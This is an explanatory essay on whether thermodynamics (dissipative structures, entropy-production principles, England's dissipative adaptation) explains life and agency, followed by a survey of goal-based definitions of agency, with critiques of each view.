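The voltage stirs the oil and gives each bead a positive and a negative side, so the beads attract one another. The beads start in the middle of the dish and line up in strings that reach outwards. When one string touches the ring, the current jumps and the beads form a tree with swaying branches. Charge from the electrode collects on the oil, the beads at the branch tips pick it up, and the trunk carries it to the ring. The current also produces the forces that hold the tree together, so the tree falls apart if the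 voltage is switched off.

Nearly all the electrical power ends up as heat, so the rate of entropy production is the voltage times the current, divided by the temperature. At 26 kilovolts, 50 microamps and 298 K, it comes to

$$\Sigma = \frac{VI}{T} = \frac{26{,}000 \times 0.00005}{298} \approx 4.4\ \text{mW/K}.$$

A resting person produces about seventy times as much.

Repeated trials at the same voltage produced trees of very different shapes, but the final entropy production was always almost the same. The researchers then tested whether the tree's wandering had a direction. They moved the electrode off centre, so that the tree could draw more current from some parts of the ring than others, and used two plastic gates to confine the foot of a branchless tree to a low-current stretch. The tree went back and forth between the gates. When they opened one, it moved to a place where it drew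 more current.

In another trial, they let the tree reach its preferred place, then dislodged it by tilting the dish 5 degrees for 5 seconds. It went back once the dish was level. When they coated part of the ring with a high-resistance material, the tree travelled as far as the coating and then backed away. The tree could also repair itself. A broken branch formed again, and severed beads reattached, sometimes in a new arrangement, until the current returned to its earlier level.

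The beads also tended to form one long tree instead of many short ones. When Kondepudi and colleagues arranged 20 beads by hand in various ways, a single tree of 20 drew the most current and ten trees of two drew the least. After repeated tilting, the short trees joined into longer ones, and longer trees were more likely to regain their original length.

Returning to a preferred place isn't remarkable in itself, since pendulums do it too. What is unusual about the tree is that the current it moves towards is also what holds it together. But the tree behind the gates stayed in one piece on the smaller current. The experiment therefore shows movement towards more energy, which isn't quite the same as movement that the tree needs in order to last. (Whether the tree is an agent is a further question.)

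### Nanotubes and swimming pellets

Schwink (2015), in *Nanotubes self-organize and wiggle*, reports a similar experiment by the University of Illinois physicists Andrey Belkin, Alfred Hubler and Alexey Bezryadin. They suspended carbon nanotubes in a non-conducting fluid between electrodes 1 centimetre apart and applied 400 volts through a 100-megaohm resistor. The nanotubes linked up into conducting chains, then sprouted side branches that let more current through. At first, the heat and charge from this current kept setting off avalanches that destroyed the chains. Later, the branches only drew back during an avalanche and reconnected afterwards, wiggling like an insect's legs. Eventually the avalanches stopped, and the chains produced entropy at or near the maximum possible rate.

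The resistor makes it possible to say what that maximum is. If the chains have resistance $R$ and the resistor has resistance $R_s$, the power that the chains turn into heat is

$$P = \frac{V^2 R}{(R + R_s)^2}.$$

The chains produce the most heat, 0.4 milliwatts, when $R = R_s$. If their resistance fell further, they would produce less heat, but the whole circuit would produce more. So whether the chains have reached the maximum depends on whether the resistor counts as part of the system.

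Bezryadin compared the chains to living things, which also gain access to new stores of energy and are set back by extinctions. He thought that real organisms were still far from their maximum, and that life would reach a definitely stable phase only if it consumed all the Sun's free energy. The team acknowledged that the comparison needed more work, in particular to show that their "wiggling bugs" can multiply.

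*Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* (Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon, 2020) describes a chemical example, in which irregular pellets of benzoquinone float on water. As a pellet dissolves, it changes the surface tension around it, and this pushes it along. Several pellets tend to gather into a flock that moves as one, usually towards water that contains less benzoquinone, where the pellets dissolve faster and produce more entropy. Flocks move towards a hot probe and away from a cold one. If one pellet contains iron, the whole flock follows a magnet so weak that it barely affects that pellet when it is alone.

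Unlike the beads, the pellets are their own fuel, so a flock that finds fresher water dissolves sooner. Moving towards faster dissipation helps the bead tree hold together but shortens the flock's life, so it can't be the same thing as self-maintenance.

### Maximum entropy production

Experiments like these have encouraged the maximum entropy production principle, a general hypothesis that a system away from equilibrium develops in whatever way produces entropy as fast as its circumstances allow. If this were true of all matter, there would be a physical reason to expect systems that get better and better at gathering energy.

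Not all matter moves toward states that produce more entropy, as the bead researchers pointed out. Their counterexample is an ordinary resistor at a constant voltage. The current heats the resistor, which raises its resistance and reduces the current. If the resistor warms from 300 K to 330 K and its resistance rises by 10%, the current drops by 9%. Since the temperature is also 10% higher, the rate of entropy production, $VI/T$, falls by about 17%. Prigogine proved that close to equilibrium, where flows are proportional to the forces behind them, the steady state is the one with the *least* entropy production.

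The effect of lower resistance on entropy production also depends on the power supply. At a fixed voltage, the heat produced is $V^2/R$, so beads that lower their resistance produce more entropy, but at a fixed current it is $I^2R$, so they would produce less. Earlier researchers working with smaller beads described such a system as moving towards minimum dissipation, though according to the 2015 paper, their theory was too general to predict how any bead would move.

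Kondepudi and colleagues wrote in 2015 that no theory yet explained why the current rises, or which kinds of system behave this way. They said they could have described the results in terms of current or resistance, but chose entropy production because it applies to every system out of equilibrium. They claimed only that the beads move to states of higher entropy production, not that the beads reach the highest.

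The researchers were less careful in their 2020 paper. In the *Review Reports* published alongside it, one reviewer complained that the manuscript kept saying the structures maximise entropy production when the earlier papers had not. The reviewer suggested a good test, which was to build trees by hand that might conduct even better, for example with trunks two beads wide or with branches that join up, and then switch on the voltage. If those trees conduct better but collapse into the usual kind, the beads aren't seeking the maximum. The published paper says that its findings do little to support or oppose the idea that maximum entropy production drives evolution, and that the researchers "remain largely agnostic", but it still describes the beads as selecting shapes that maximise the current.

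Another reviewer twice recommended rejection, partly because the paper sharply divides machines from organisms. The paper argues that a machine's entropy production is waste, whereas an organism's sustains it. The reviewer answered that the same equations describe organisms and chemical reactors, and that a reactor's internal structure also depends on what flows through it.

The paper also tries to connect dissipation with natural selection. If two species are otherwise alike, the one that gathers more energy should do better. But the paper also says that a species that wastes less energy as heat should do better, and these advantages have opposite effects on entropy production. An animal that needs half as much food to raise the same number of young is fitter and produces less entropy, so selection for gathering energy is not the same as selection for dissipating it.

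### Irreversibility and heat

The physicist Jeremy England started from better-established physics. Take a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature $T$, and compare the probability of some microscopic sequence of events with the probability of the same sequence in reverse. Their ratio is

$$\frac{\pi(\text{forward})}{\pi(\text{reverse})} = e^{Q/kT},$$

where $Q$ is the heat that the forward sequence releases and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The quantity $kT$ is roughly the energy of random thermal jostling. A sequence that releases $10\,kT$ of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

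England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, extended this from single sequences to broad conditions, such as "one bacterium in the flask" (I) and "two bacteria in the flask" (II). In the general form that he published a year later, and with entropy in units of $k$, the result is

$$\frac{\langle Q \rangle}{kT} + \Delta S_{\text{int}} \;\ge\; \ln \frac{\pi(\text{I} \to \text{II})}{\pi(\text{II} \to \text{I})}.$$

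The left side is the total entropy that the change produces in the system and its surroundings. The ordinary second law requires only that this total isn't negative, whereas England's version sets a minimum that is higher the harder the change is to undo. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derived the same relation without assuming random dynamics.

For something that copies itself, England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, wrote $g$ for the rate at which it makes copies and $\delta$ for the rate at which a new copy turns back into its ingredients. Making a copy must then produce at least

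$$\Delta s_{\text{tot}} \ge \ln \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

A molecule that copies itself a thousand times as often as its copies revert has to produce at least 6.9 units of entropy per copy. The same formula limits the copying rate to $\delta e^{\Delta s_{\text{tot}}}$, where $\delta$ is the reversion rate. England concluded that a replicator's greatest possible fitness depends on how well it exploits the energy around it. A more fragile replicator also has a higher limit, because its $\delta$ is larger. The formula gives only an upper limit, so releasing more heat allows faster growth but doesn't cause it.

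### Bacteria and RNA

In his preprint, England applied the bound to *E. coli*. This required the probability that a new cell would turn back into food within the 20 minutes it takes to divide. He argued that this must be less likely than all of the cell's 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together, breaking by themselves in that time. One such bond typically lasts about 600 years. The other cell would also have to end the 20 minutes without having grown, and England allowed for this by doubling the exponent in the probability. The minimum came to about $75\,kT$ of heat per bond, plus at most $10\,kT$ for the order inside the new cell. Real bacteria release about $220\,kT$ per bond, less than three times the minimum.

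That estimate suggested that bacteria were close to the physical limit, but Food Processing's *Beware of the speed of E. coli replication* gives England's later estimate that the minimum is only a little more than one-sixth of the actual heat.

England's other example was an RNA molecule that doubles in about an hour in the laboratory and whose bonds last about four years. He calculated that copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the actual reaction releases about 10. By his figures, DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16. The reaction doesn't release that much, so DNA could not copy itself this way at the same speed. England thought this might help explain why RNA came before DNA.

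Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general relation between irreversibility and heat but rejects this use of it. (He is the Kolchinsky who helped to develop the theory of semantic information.) His argument starts with a molecule $X$ that copies itself from an ingredient $A$. The copying reaction can run backwards:

$$X + A \rightleftharpoons 2X.$$

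$X$ can also form from $A$ without help, and decay back into it:

$$A \rightleftharpoons X.$$

Copying and unaided formation both turn one $A$ into one $X$, so they involve the same change in free energy and must have the same ratio of forward to backward events. Suppose copying happens a thousand times as often as its reverse. Then unaided formation must also happen a thousand times as often as unaided decay. If unaided decay is ten times as common as the reverse of copying, unaided formation must be ten times as common as copying. In that case $X$ mostly forms unaided and is hardly a replicator. So nothing can both copy itself and revert to its ingredients at steady rates per individual, although England's model of a growing population assumes that something can.

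Real replicators avoid this because they decay into something else. A dead bacterium, for example, doesn't turn back into sugar and oxygen. But its decay is a separate process with its own energetics, so the heat of copying puts no general limit on it. England used such decay processes to estimate $\delta$, assuming that true reversal must be slower still. That assumption can fail badly for RNA. When pyrophosphate, the by-product of copying, is plentiful, the copying reaction can run backwards in as little as a minute per unit of RNA, compared with four years for breakage by water.

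The assumption may well hold for bacteria, but the bound is then so low that it is almost uninformative. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* die per generation. With that as the decay rate, the formula requires a dividing cell to dissipate at least $7.6\,kT$, which is less than it gets from one molecule of ATP, its main fuel. It actually dissipates about $3.3 \times 10^{11}\,kT$. This seems to refute the claim that bacteria grow near a thermodynamic limit, which was the best quantitative reason for linking fitness to dissipation.

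### Dissipative adaptation

In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), Perunov, Marsland and England made a broader proposal that doesn't involve copying. They considered matter under a drive, an outside influence that varies over time and can do work on the matter, such as daylight or a shaking machine. Different arrangements of the same particles absorb different amounts of this work. A child's swing, for example, absorbs much more energy if the pushes match its natural rhythm.

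Particles moving at random under an external drive will sometimes fall into an arrangement that absorbs work from it well. The extra energy can carry them over a barrier into a new arrangement. If that energy then escapes as heat, they lack the energy to return. Over time, the matter should drift towards states whose history involved absorbing and dissipating a lot of work, and these states may look designed for that drive. England calls this dissipative adaptation.

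The formal version compares the probabilities of two outcomes, II and III, from the same start:

$$\ln \frac{P_{\text{II}}}{P_{\text{III}}} = \Delta \ln \Omega + \ln \frac{R_{\text{II}}}{R_{\text{III}}} + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi.$$

Each term on the right is a difference between the two outcomes.

| Term | Outcome it favours, other things being equal |
|---|---|
| $\Omega$, number of microscopic arrangements | The more disordered one |
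| $R$, reversal probability | The one from which the system could more easily return to its start |
| $\Psi$, average dissipation | The one whose history released more heat |
| $\Phi$, fluctuations in dissipation | The one whose history released heat more reliably |

The second row is there because a low barrier makes a change easier in both directions, so a state that is easy to leave is often easy to reach.

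Perunov and colleagues illustrate the theory with a particle in the middle of three positions in a row. The barriers on either side are equal, so it hops left as often as right. If the left barrier and the energy of the left position rise and fall together very fast, the particle tends to hop left when that barrier is low. The left position is also low then, so the hop releases heat. Returning is no easier than before, because a particle on the left always faces the same climb. With barriers of $10\,kT$, this makes hops to the left about 27 times as frequent as hops to the right. But the example works because its designers chose movements that keep the reversal probability the same on both sides.

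### A chemistry that found its rhythm, and one that didn't

In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Kachman, Owen and England (2017) looked for the effect in a more complex system. They simulated twenty particles that randomly form and break springy bonds, with roughly $10^{39}$ possible networks. Each network has its own set of frequencies at which it vibrates easily. The researchers pushed one particle back and forth at a fixed frequency and let the bonds change.

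The networks that emerged were unusually likely to vibrate at the frequency of the pushing, and they absorbed more work than random networks. This held for a range of frequencies. The changes that raised a network's absorption were harder to reverse and tended to involve a burst of extra work, as dissipative adaptation requires.

However, the mechanism depended on how the bonds responded to stretching. Kachman and colleagues had used "catch bonds", which are less likely to break when stretched. A resonating network stretches its bonds more, so it lasted longer. When they changed the rule so that stretched bonds snapped sooner, resonating networks broke apart. The "shattered" networks that remained absorbed less work than networks that had never been driven.

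The researchers count both results as dissipative adaptation because in both cases the final state depended on work the system had absorbed. This is consistent with their definition, but it means that the theory doesn't predict energy-seeking. They also note that bonds between atoms, unlike the catch bonds, would be expected to break faster under strain. The simulation in which energy-seeking did not prevail therefore used the more ordinary kind of bond.

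The heat each outcome releases isn't enough to predict which is more likely, because the terms of the equation aren't independent. Suppose two outcomes are equally disordered and equally likely, but one reliably releases $50\,kT$ more heat. Its reversal must then be $e^{50}$ times less likely, so the two terms cancel exactly. If its reversal were $e^{60}$ times less likely, the outcome that releases *less* heat would be about 22,000 times as probable. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, passes on a similar point from an anonymous referee, that a path that absorbs work is more likely than its reverse but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same starting point.

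The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* applies this to a seed in a sunlit patch of soil. Whether the seed grows into a tree or rots, nearly all the sunlight ends up as heat, so the dissipation is about the same. The rotten seed is closer to equilibrium, and rotting seems easier to reverse than growing a whole tree, so the remaining terms appear to favour rot. Nobody can calculate these reversal probabilities, and Kolchinsky warns against trusting common sense about events this unlikely. But that objection applies equally to using the equation to predict life, so one has to study seeds to find out whether a seed will grow.

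### Drawing values from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a political movement that wants to speed up technological and economic growth, draws on England's theory. One of its main texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared under the name Beff Jezos and cites *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. A passage quoted in the essay on predictive power describes a "thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations" that are better at extracting free energy and turning it into utility. The movement aims to follow this "will of the universe".

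The argument is roughly that driven matter adapts to capture and use more free energy. Life, markets and civilisations are products of this process, and intelligence makes them better at it. The conclusion is that nature is already moving towards growth, and that people do better to help it along than to resist it.

The essay first replies that even a real tendency in nature wouldn't show that anyone ought to promote it. Many infants also used to die of natural causes, and people were right to prevent those deaths where they could. The essay adds that a tendency people are free to resist can't be very strong, since someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose to resist gravity.

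The physics doesn't support the conclusion either. The theory applies to systems driven by an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has no known outside source. The Earth does have one, but sunlight turns into heat whether it falls on a forest or on bare rock. Mercury, which is smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, takes in roughly as much sunlight and has no life.

Civilisation is a poor way to produce entropy. By England's figures, growing a kilogram of *E. coli* (dry weight) produces about $10^{27}\,k$ of entropy. Dropping a kilogram of any matter into a black hole with the mass of the Sun produces about $10^{47}\,k$.

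A defender could fairly answer that the e/acc text refers to turning free energy into *utility*, and nothing gets any use out of a black hole. One commenter who otherwise agreed with the essay also saw some sense in the movement's attitude to waste, since being frugal amid plenty can cause needless suffering. Both points are reasonable, but they appeal to what is good for people. Once people judge uses of energy by their utility, thermodynamics no longer supplies their values and only limits how they can act on them.

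### When a structure has to predict

Flames and convection cells dissipate energy without forecasting anything, so dissipation alone can't explain why some structures make forecasts. *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation* (Ueltzhöffer, 2020) proposes that the explanation is how much energy is available relative to what a structure needs. A dissipative structure has to get enough work out of the energy flowing through it to maintain itself. A wasteful structure can last when there is far more energy than it needs, but only a very efficient one can last when there is barely enough.

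Efficiency is connected with prediction by a result from 2012. Let $I_{\text{mem}}$ be the information that a system's state carries about the present state of its surroundings, and $I_{\text{pred}}$ the information that it carries about their next state. Then

$$I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}} \le \frac{\langle W_{\text{diss}} \rangle}{kT}.$$

Storing information that doesn't help predict what comes next wastes energy. The system must waste at least $0.69\,kT$ of work for each useless bit, so a structure with little energy to spare can't hold much useless memory.

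This doesn't fully explain forecasting, because a structure with no memory also wastes nothing on useless memory. Ueltzhöffer proposes conditions for an experiment that would favour forecasting. The energy supply should be hard to tap, and it should vary over time so that a structure that can anticipate it can tap it more easily. The system should have enough possible states for complicated structures to form. The most work that any structure could extract should only just exceed the least that it needs for upkeep. He predicts that under these conditions, structures will appear that behave like agents and anticipate their energy supply.

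Suppose upkeep takes 90 units of work, a structure with perfect timing gets 100, and one that takes energy at random gets 70. Only the one with perfect timing survives. If the supply were ten times as rich, both would survive. Likewise, Sowinski and colleagues' simulated forager can live indefinitely without a sensor when food is plentiful. But they gave the forager its sensor and the rule for using it. Ueltzhöffer predicts that such things would form by themselves, and his paper argues for this without a simulation.

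He expects tight budgets to become more common as structures build on one another. Sunlight supports plants, for instance, which support grazing animals. Each new layer lives on what the previous one makes available. He argues that the differences a layer can exploit get smaller while its upkeep needs do not, so the most efficient and most predictive structures should appear last.

Moroz and Chong (2026), in *Acceleration of Energy Dissipation by Biological Systems*, describe a similar series of levels, from self-copying molecules through cells, multicellular organisms and insect colonies to human society with its machines. They think each level arose when structures at the level below began to cooperate, and they explain the sequence by a principle that energy dissipates as fast as possible. Their evidence is a broad outline of evolution and the exponential growth of energy use in modern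 economies. This shows that dissipation by living things has increased, but not that a law of physics required it to. By their own account, the energy in the biomass that multicellular life produces is much less than 1% of the energy in sunlight, which is a small share if the purpose of life is to speed up dissipation.

Moroz and Chong's ladder also differs from Ueltzhöffer's in that each new level opens up new sources of energy, as when people began using coal, oil and uranium. This affects his prediction, because a society that has just discovered oil has more energy to spare than before, yet it forecasts more than any animal does. Scarcity may explain how prediction began, but it doesn't explain why the best predictors also have the most energy to spare.

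## Definitions of agency that do not require self-maintenance

Many philosophers and AI researchers prefer a definition closer to ordinary usage, in which an agent is something directed at a goal, and staying in existence is only one possible goal. A guided missile fits this definition because it follows a moving target and corrects for the wind, even though it destroys itself when it succeeds. It isn't an agent under most of the accounts covered so far, because it doesn't repair itself, find its own fuel or make more missiles.

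The case for defining agency by goals is strong. To judge whether something is acting, people usually ask what it is trying to do and whether it would change course if circumstances changed, rather than what would happen to its parts if it stopped. An agent must last long enough to reach its goal, but lasting is then only a means, and some goals take very little time. Supporters of self-maintenance also have to assume that survival is a goal, so they might as well define agency by goals from the start.

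This view still has to explain what having a goal consists in, if not in staying alive.

### The intentional stance

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whether something is an agent depends on how best to predict what it will do. He distinguished three ways of making predictions, which Bourrat and Barron (2026) explain in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics and the thing's physical state. The design stance relies on the purpose of the thing and its parts, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

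A good chess player can often guess a chess program's next move by assuming that the program wants to win and knows the rules. Nobody could predict the move from the currents in the chip, and working through the code by hand would take far too long. In Dennett's view, the success of predictions like the player's justifies saying that a system has goals.

However, one can take the intentional stance towards anything, even a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be at 20 °C and "believes" it is at 18. We can already predict from the design stance that the switch will close below 20 °C, so there is little reason to call the thermostat an agent. But by the same reasoning, whether the chess program is an agent depends on the observer. An engineer with a fast enough computer could predict every move from the code and would have no use for the intentional stance, although the program would be the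 same.

Bourrat and Barron therefore separate whether goal talk is useful from whether a system is a candidate for having goals. "The heart is for pumping blood" usefully summarizes a lot of fluid mechanics and muscle chemistry, but they don't think a heart is a candidate. Their test is to imagine removing a thing and putting it back at a random place in its normal environment. A bacterium, an animal or a whole honeybee colony would usually survive and reproduce, but a gene or a heart wouldn't, because it works only in a particular place within something larger. This test keeps self-maintenance as a requirement for being a candidate, but it doesn't settle which candidates really have goals.

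### Optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint looks for goals in how a physical system behaves. An optimising system tends to move from a large set of possible states, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint treats builders, their materials and the site as a single optimising system, rather than starting with an agent separate from its surroundings. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders replace it the next day, and the site still ends up with the house on the blueprint.

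Another of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replaces it with

$$x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2),$$

which moves the guess downhill on the function $(x^2-2)^2$. From a guess of 1, the first step gives 1.004, and later steps creep up to 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it creeps back down to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after interference of this kind.

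The program reliably recovers only from positive numbers up to about 15, so the basin is smaller than Flint's, which includes every number the computer can store. Changing the guess to −1 sends the program to −1.414, and changing it to 100 makes the guesses grow until the program fails. Flint stresses that every basin has an edge, and says that an optimising system "dies" when something pushes it over that edge. In this sense, a system can die while staying intact, because it only has to lose its tendency to reach the target.

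A satellite isn't an optimising system, since a nudge simply leaves it in a new orbit. A bottle cap isn't one either, because it keeps water in but doesn't bring spilled water back. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley does qualify, though, and so does a tree growing to its full size. Flint doesn't call these agents, and describes how optimising systems differ in three respects:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A barrier stops a rolling ball, but a robot with the job of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over.
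- **Duality** is how clearly one can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on. This is easy for the robot and the ball, but a tree has no such division.
- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot carry the ball uphill. To change the shape of a tree's leaves, one would have to edit the DNA in all its cells.

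Retargetability seems closest to the ordinary idea of having a goal, because a retargetable system could have had a different goal while nearly everything else about it stayed the same. By that measure, a robot is a better example of an agent than a tree, while the self-maintenance accounts imply roughly the reverse.

Flint also treats energy as a background condition, whereas in Kokotajlo's loops and the protocell, obtaining it is much of what the agent does. A sealed building site would eventually run out of food and power, and everything on it would decay, so Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or asking only whether the system approaches its target up to some time $T$.

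One critic objected that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. If optimisation were enough to make something an agent, a pandemic and runaway global warming would belong in the same category as a dangerous AI system, although they need very different remedies.

### Acting differently in a different world

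In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar (the co-author of *P₂B*) and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (the rule that links what it observes to what it does) if its actions affected the world differently. This definition requires something like learning.

One example in *Discovering Agents* is a firm that sets a price. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different amount. To put numbers on this, suppose it sells $a - bp$ items at price $p$, and each costs $c$ to make. Its profit is $(p - c)(a - bp)$, which is highest when

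$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{b} + c\right).$$

With $a = 100$ and $c = 10$, the best price is 55 if $b = 1$ and 30 if $b = 2$. A firm that cuts its price from 55 to 30 when it learns that $b$ has doubled is responding to a change in the effect of its prices. A rock in a pipe doesn't adapt like this when the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

The formal version uses causal models that include both things and the rules by which they respond to one another. In the pricing example, $b$ describes one such rule and the firm's pricing policy is another. An experimenter can change $b$ and see whether the policy changes in response. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for finding agents in data. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also hoped to find agents without naming them in advance, but they search for information that helps a system survive, while the algorithm from Kenton and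 colleagues doesn't use survival as a criterion.

The thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. It would still turn the heater on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But *Discovering Agents* adds that designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. The same applies to most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. These systems would change their policy only if someone retrained them, so the agent is the training process.

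Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, develop the causal definition into three requirements. A system has to act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They allow for degrees of agency. A thermostat has no model of outcomes and can't adapt. A robotic gripper may have a model of how its grip moves an object, and adjust its grip after a failure. People can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted otherwise.

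Miehling and colleagues call this autonomy in means, which is weaker than autonomy in ends, where a system generates its own goals. Much of the disagreement with the self-maintenance accounts is about this difference. Barandiaran could accept that the gripper chooses its means well and still deny that it is an agent, because somebody else decided its purpose.

### Splitting an agent into parts

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas divide agency into four features that are usually found together in a person: goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan and the ability to carry out plans. They point out that different systems can supply different features. Someone who consults a coach brings the goal and describes the situation, and the coach suggests a plan. A doctor who follows the wishes of a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal.

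A system can be good at planning without wanting anything. Route-finding software can plan a journey to any address without wanting to go there. People can also plan things they have no desire to do, as when they work out how a burglar would get into their house so they can fit better locks. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas acknowledge that it may be hard in practice to build a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals.

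The four features occur together in organisms because, for example, an animal that plans well but never wants food will starve. Engineers don't face this constraint, because a machine's owner can supply its goals and its electricity. If Cotton-Barratt and Douglas are right, asking which features a system has, and who or what supplies the rest, is often more useful than asking whether it is an agent. This approach works less well when someone needs a yes or no answer, and it doesn't settle where the larger agent ends. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas note, for example, that money lets people act through others, so a rich person's agency might extend to everyone they pay.

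### Missiles, salmon and martyrs

Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to fresh water, swim upriver on stored fat, spawn and soon die. Males of the small Australian marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and liver damage and die shortly after the breeding season, while males kept away from females live longer. A hunger striker refuses food for weeks and may die for a political cause. Each seems to be pursuing a goal at the cost of its own existence.

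| Case | Optimising system? | Is the intentional stance useful? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Which features of agency does it have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile | Yes, together with its target | Yes, for example to predict that it will chase a decoy flare | Not if its steering rule is fixed, but its designers would | Awareness and action, with a goal from whoever fires it |
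| Spawning salmon | Yes, together with its river | Yes | Perhaps in how it swims, but probably not in whether it spawns | All four, in a simple form |
| Hunger striker | Yes, if setbacks don't stop the campaign | Yes | Yes | All four |
| Thermostat | Yes, together with the heater and room | Hardly | No, but its designers would | Awareness and action, with a goal from its owner |

The hunger striker passes the causal test most clearly. A striker who learned that the government would never hear of the strike would have good reason to start eating again. By this test the striker is more of an agent than a healthy animal that eats by reflex, even though only the animal is keeping itself alive.

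Supporters of self-maintenance can reply that the salmon belongs to a lineage, a larger pattern that does sustain itself. Bourrat and Barron's test includes reproduction as well as survival, so it can accommodate a fish that dies after spawning. But a lineage doesn't see a waterfall or jump up it. If the lineage is the agent and the fish is only a part of it, as a heart is part of an animal, the theory no longer treats the fish as an agent, even though the fish is visibly acting. If the fish is an agent too, its success on this journey must depend on something other than its own survival, as the other side argues. Kenton and colleagues make a similar move when they add the designers to the thermostat, but theirs is easier to accept because few people mind if a thermostat isn't an agent by itself.

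The same reply can treat the hunger striker as part of a movement, which the striker's death may help to continue by bringing in recruits and money. But this makes the striker a resource that the movement uses up, and it would be strange to deny that someone is an agent in one of the most deliberate acts of their life. Some sacrifices also serve no lasting movement, as when someone drowns trying to save a stranger's child. Some causes even aim to make themselves unnecessary, as the campaign to eradicate smallpox did, and the end of smallpox would have been a failure if the campaign's goal had been to keep itself going.

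The larger pattern that the missile belongs to might be the army that fires it. But if a thief stole the missile and fired it, it would follow its target in the same way while belonging to a different pattern, or to none, so whether it was part of an agent would depend on who owned it.

A better reply separates what makes something an agent from what it aims at. A body must maintain itself to be an agent, but the agent's goals need not have anything to do with survival. The salmon and the hunger striker both qualify because each kept itself alive for years, while the missile and the thermostat don't. However, survival then no longer explains the agent's goals, and this explanation was one of the theory's main attractions. The reply also departs from the definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which requires an agent's interactions with its environment to help maintain some of its own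 processes.

If agency requires self-maintenance, two robots could behave identically all day and only one would count as an agent, because it rebuilds its worn parts at night. A supporter of this requirement can accept that result by arguing that only the robot that rebuilds itself has anything at stake. This is a reasonable answer if the definition is meant to identify things for which events can go well or badly. Goal-based definitions are better for predicting behavior, as when a pilot trying to escape a missile needs to know what it is aiming at and how it will respond.

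### Does agency explain anything?

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne object to extending the concept of agency to all organisms. In *Biological agency* (2025), they argue that evolved feedback mechanisms already explain what agency is supposed to explain. In Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is Life Just Different?*, DiFrisco says that the term gets its meaning from the way people talk about intentions, beliefs and freedom, and it isn't clear what it could mean for a bacterium.

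DiFrisco and Gawne recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the other depends on a mind that can represent goals, which only some animals have. They see no further property shared by yeast, ferns and mammals that needs the word "agency". Saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing doesn't predict when healing will fail, whereas a detailed account of the signals between cells might. They also reject the idea that simple organisms have agency to a lesser degree, comparing it to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds flew to a lesser degree.

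Their argument that behaviour doesn't reveal goals applies to Flint's definition. Animals reliably die and stay close to the ground, but neither is a goal. Flint can exclude death, because a target has to be small compared with its basin and there are vastly more ways for matter to be dead than alive. Staying close to the ground is harder to exclude, because Flint accepts the rolling ball as an optimising system. The definition alone therefore can't identify agents.

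The objection is weaker against theories of self-production. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that a cell's parts depend on one another and keep the cell going. They say only that biologists can explain this without calling the cell an agent.

The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticise, told Quanta that they had misunderstood it. She regards agency as the physical outcome of natural processes, without conscious desire, and thinks researchers can test for it. The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accuses them of a category error. For him, agency is a phenomenon to explain, not a rival to mechanisms or natural selection. Biologists still talk about photosynthesis even though they could list the molecular reactions instead. Natural selection may have given foxes a tendency to chase hares, but that doesn't predict which way a hare will turn, or whether a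 fox with cubs will chase it.

Ball is right that explaining where an ability came from doesn't explain how it works. But DiFrisco and Gawne think mechanisms should explain how it works, and Ball agrees. His comparison with photosynthesis also assumes too much, because chemists can test whether a leaf is photosynthesising, and there is no agreed test for agency. Some of the concept's supporters recognise this gap. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta that what agency adds is "a really key question", and his colleague Henry Potter wants ways to measure its different dimensions. The philosopher Samir Okasha is more doubtful and thinks the word is very often just a fancy synonym for an organism's ability to vary its responses.

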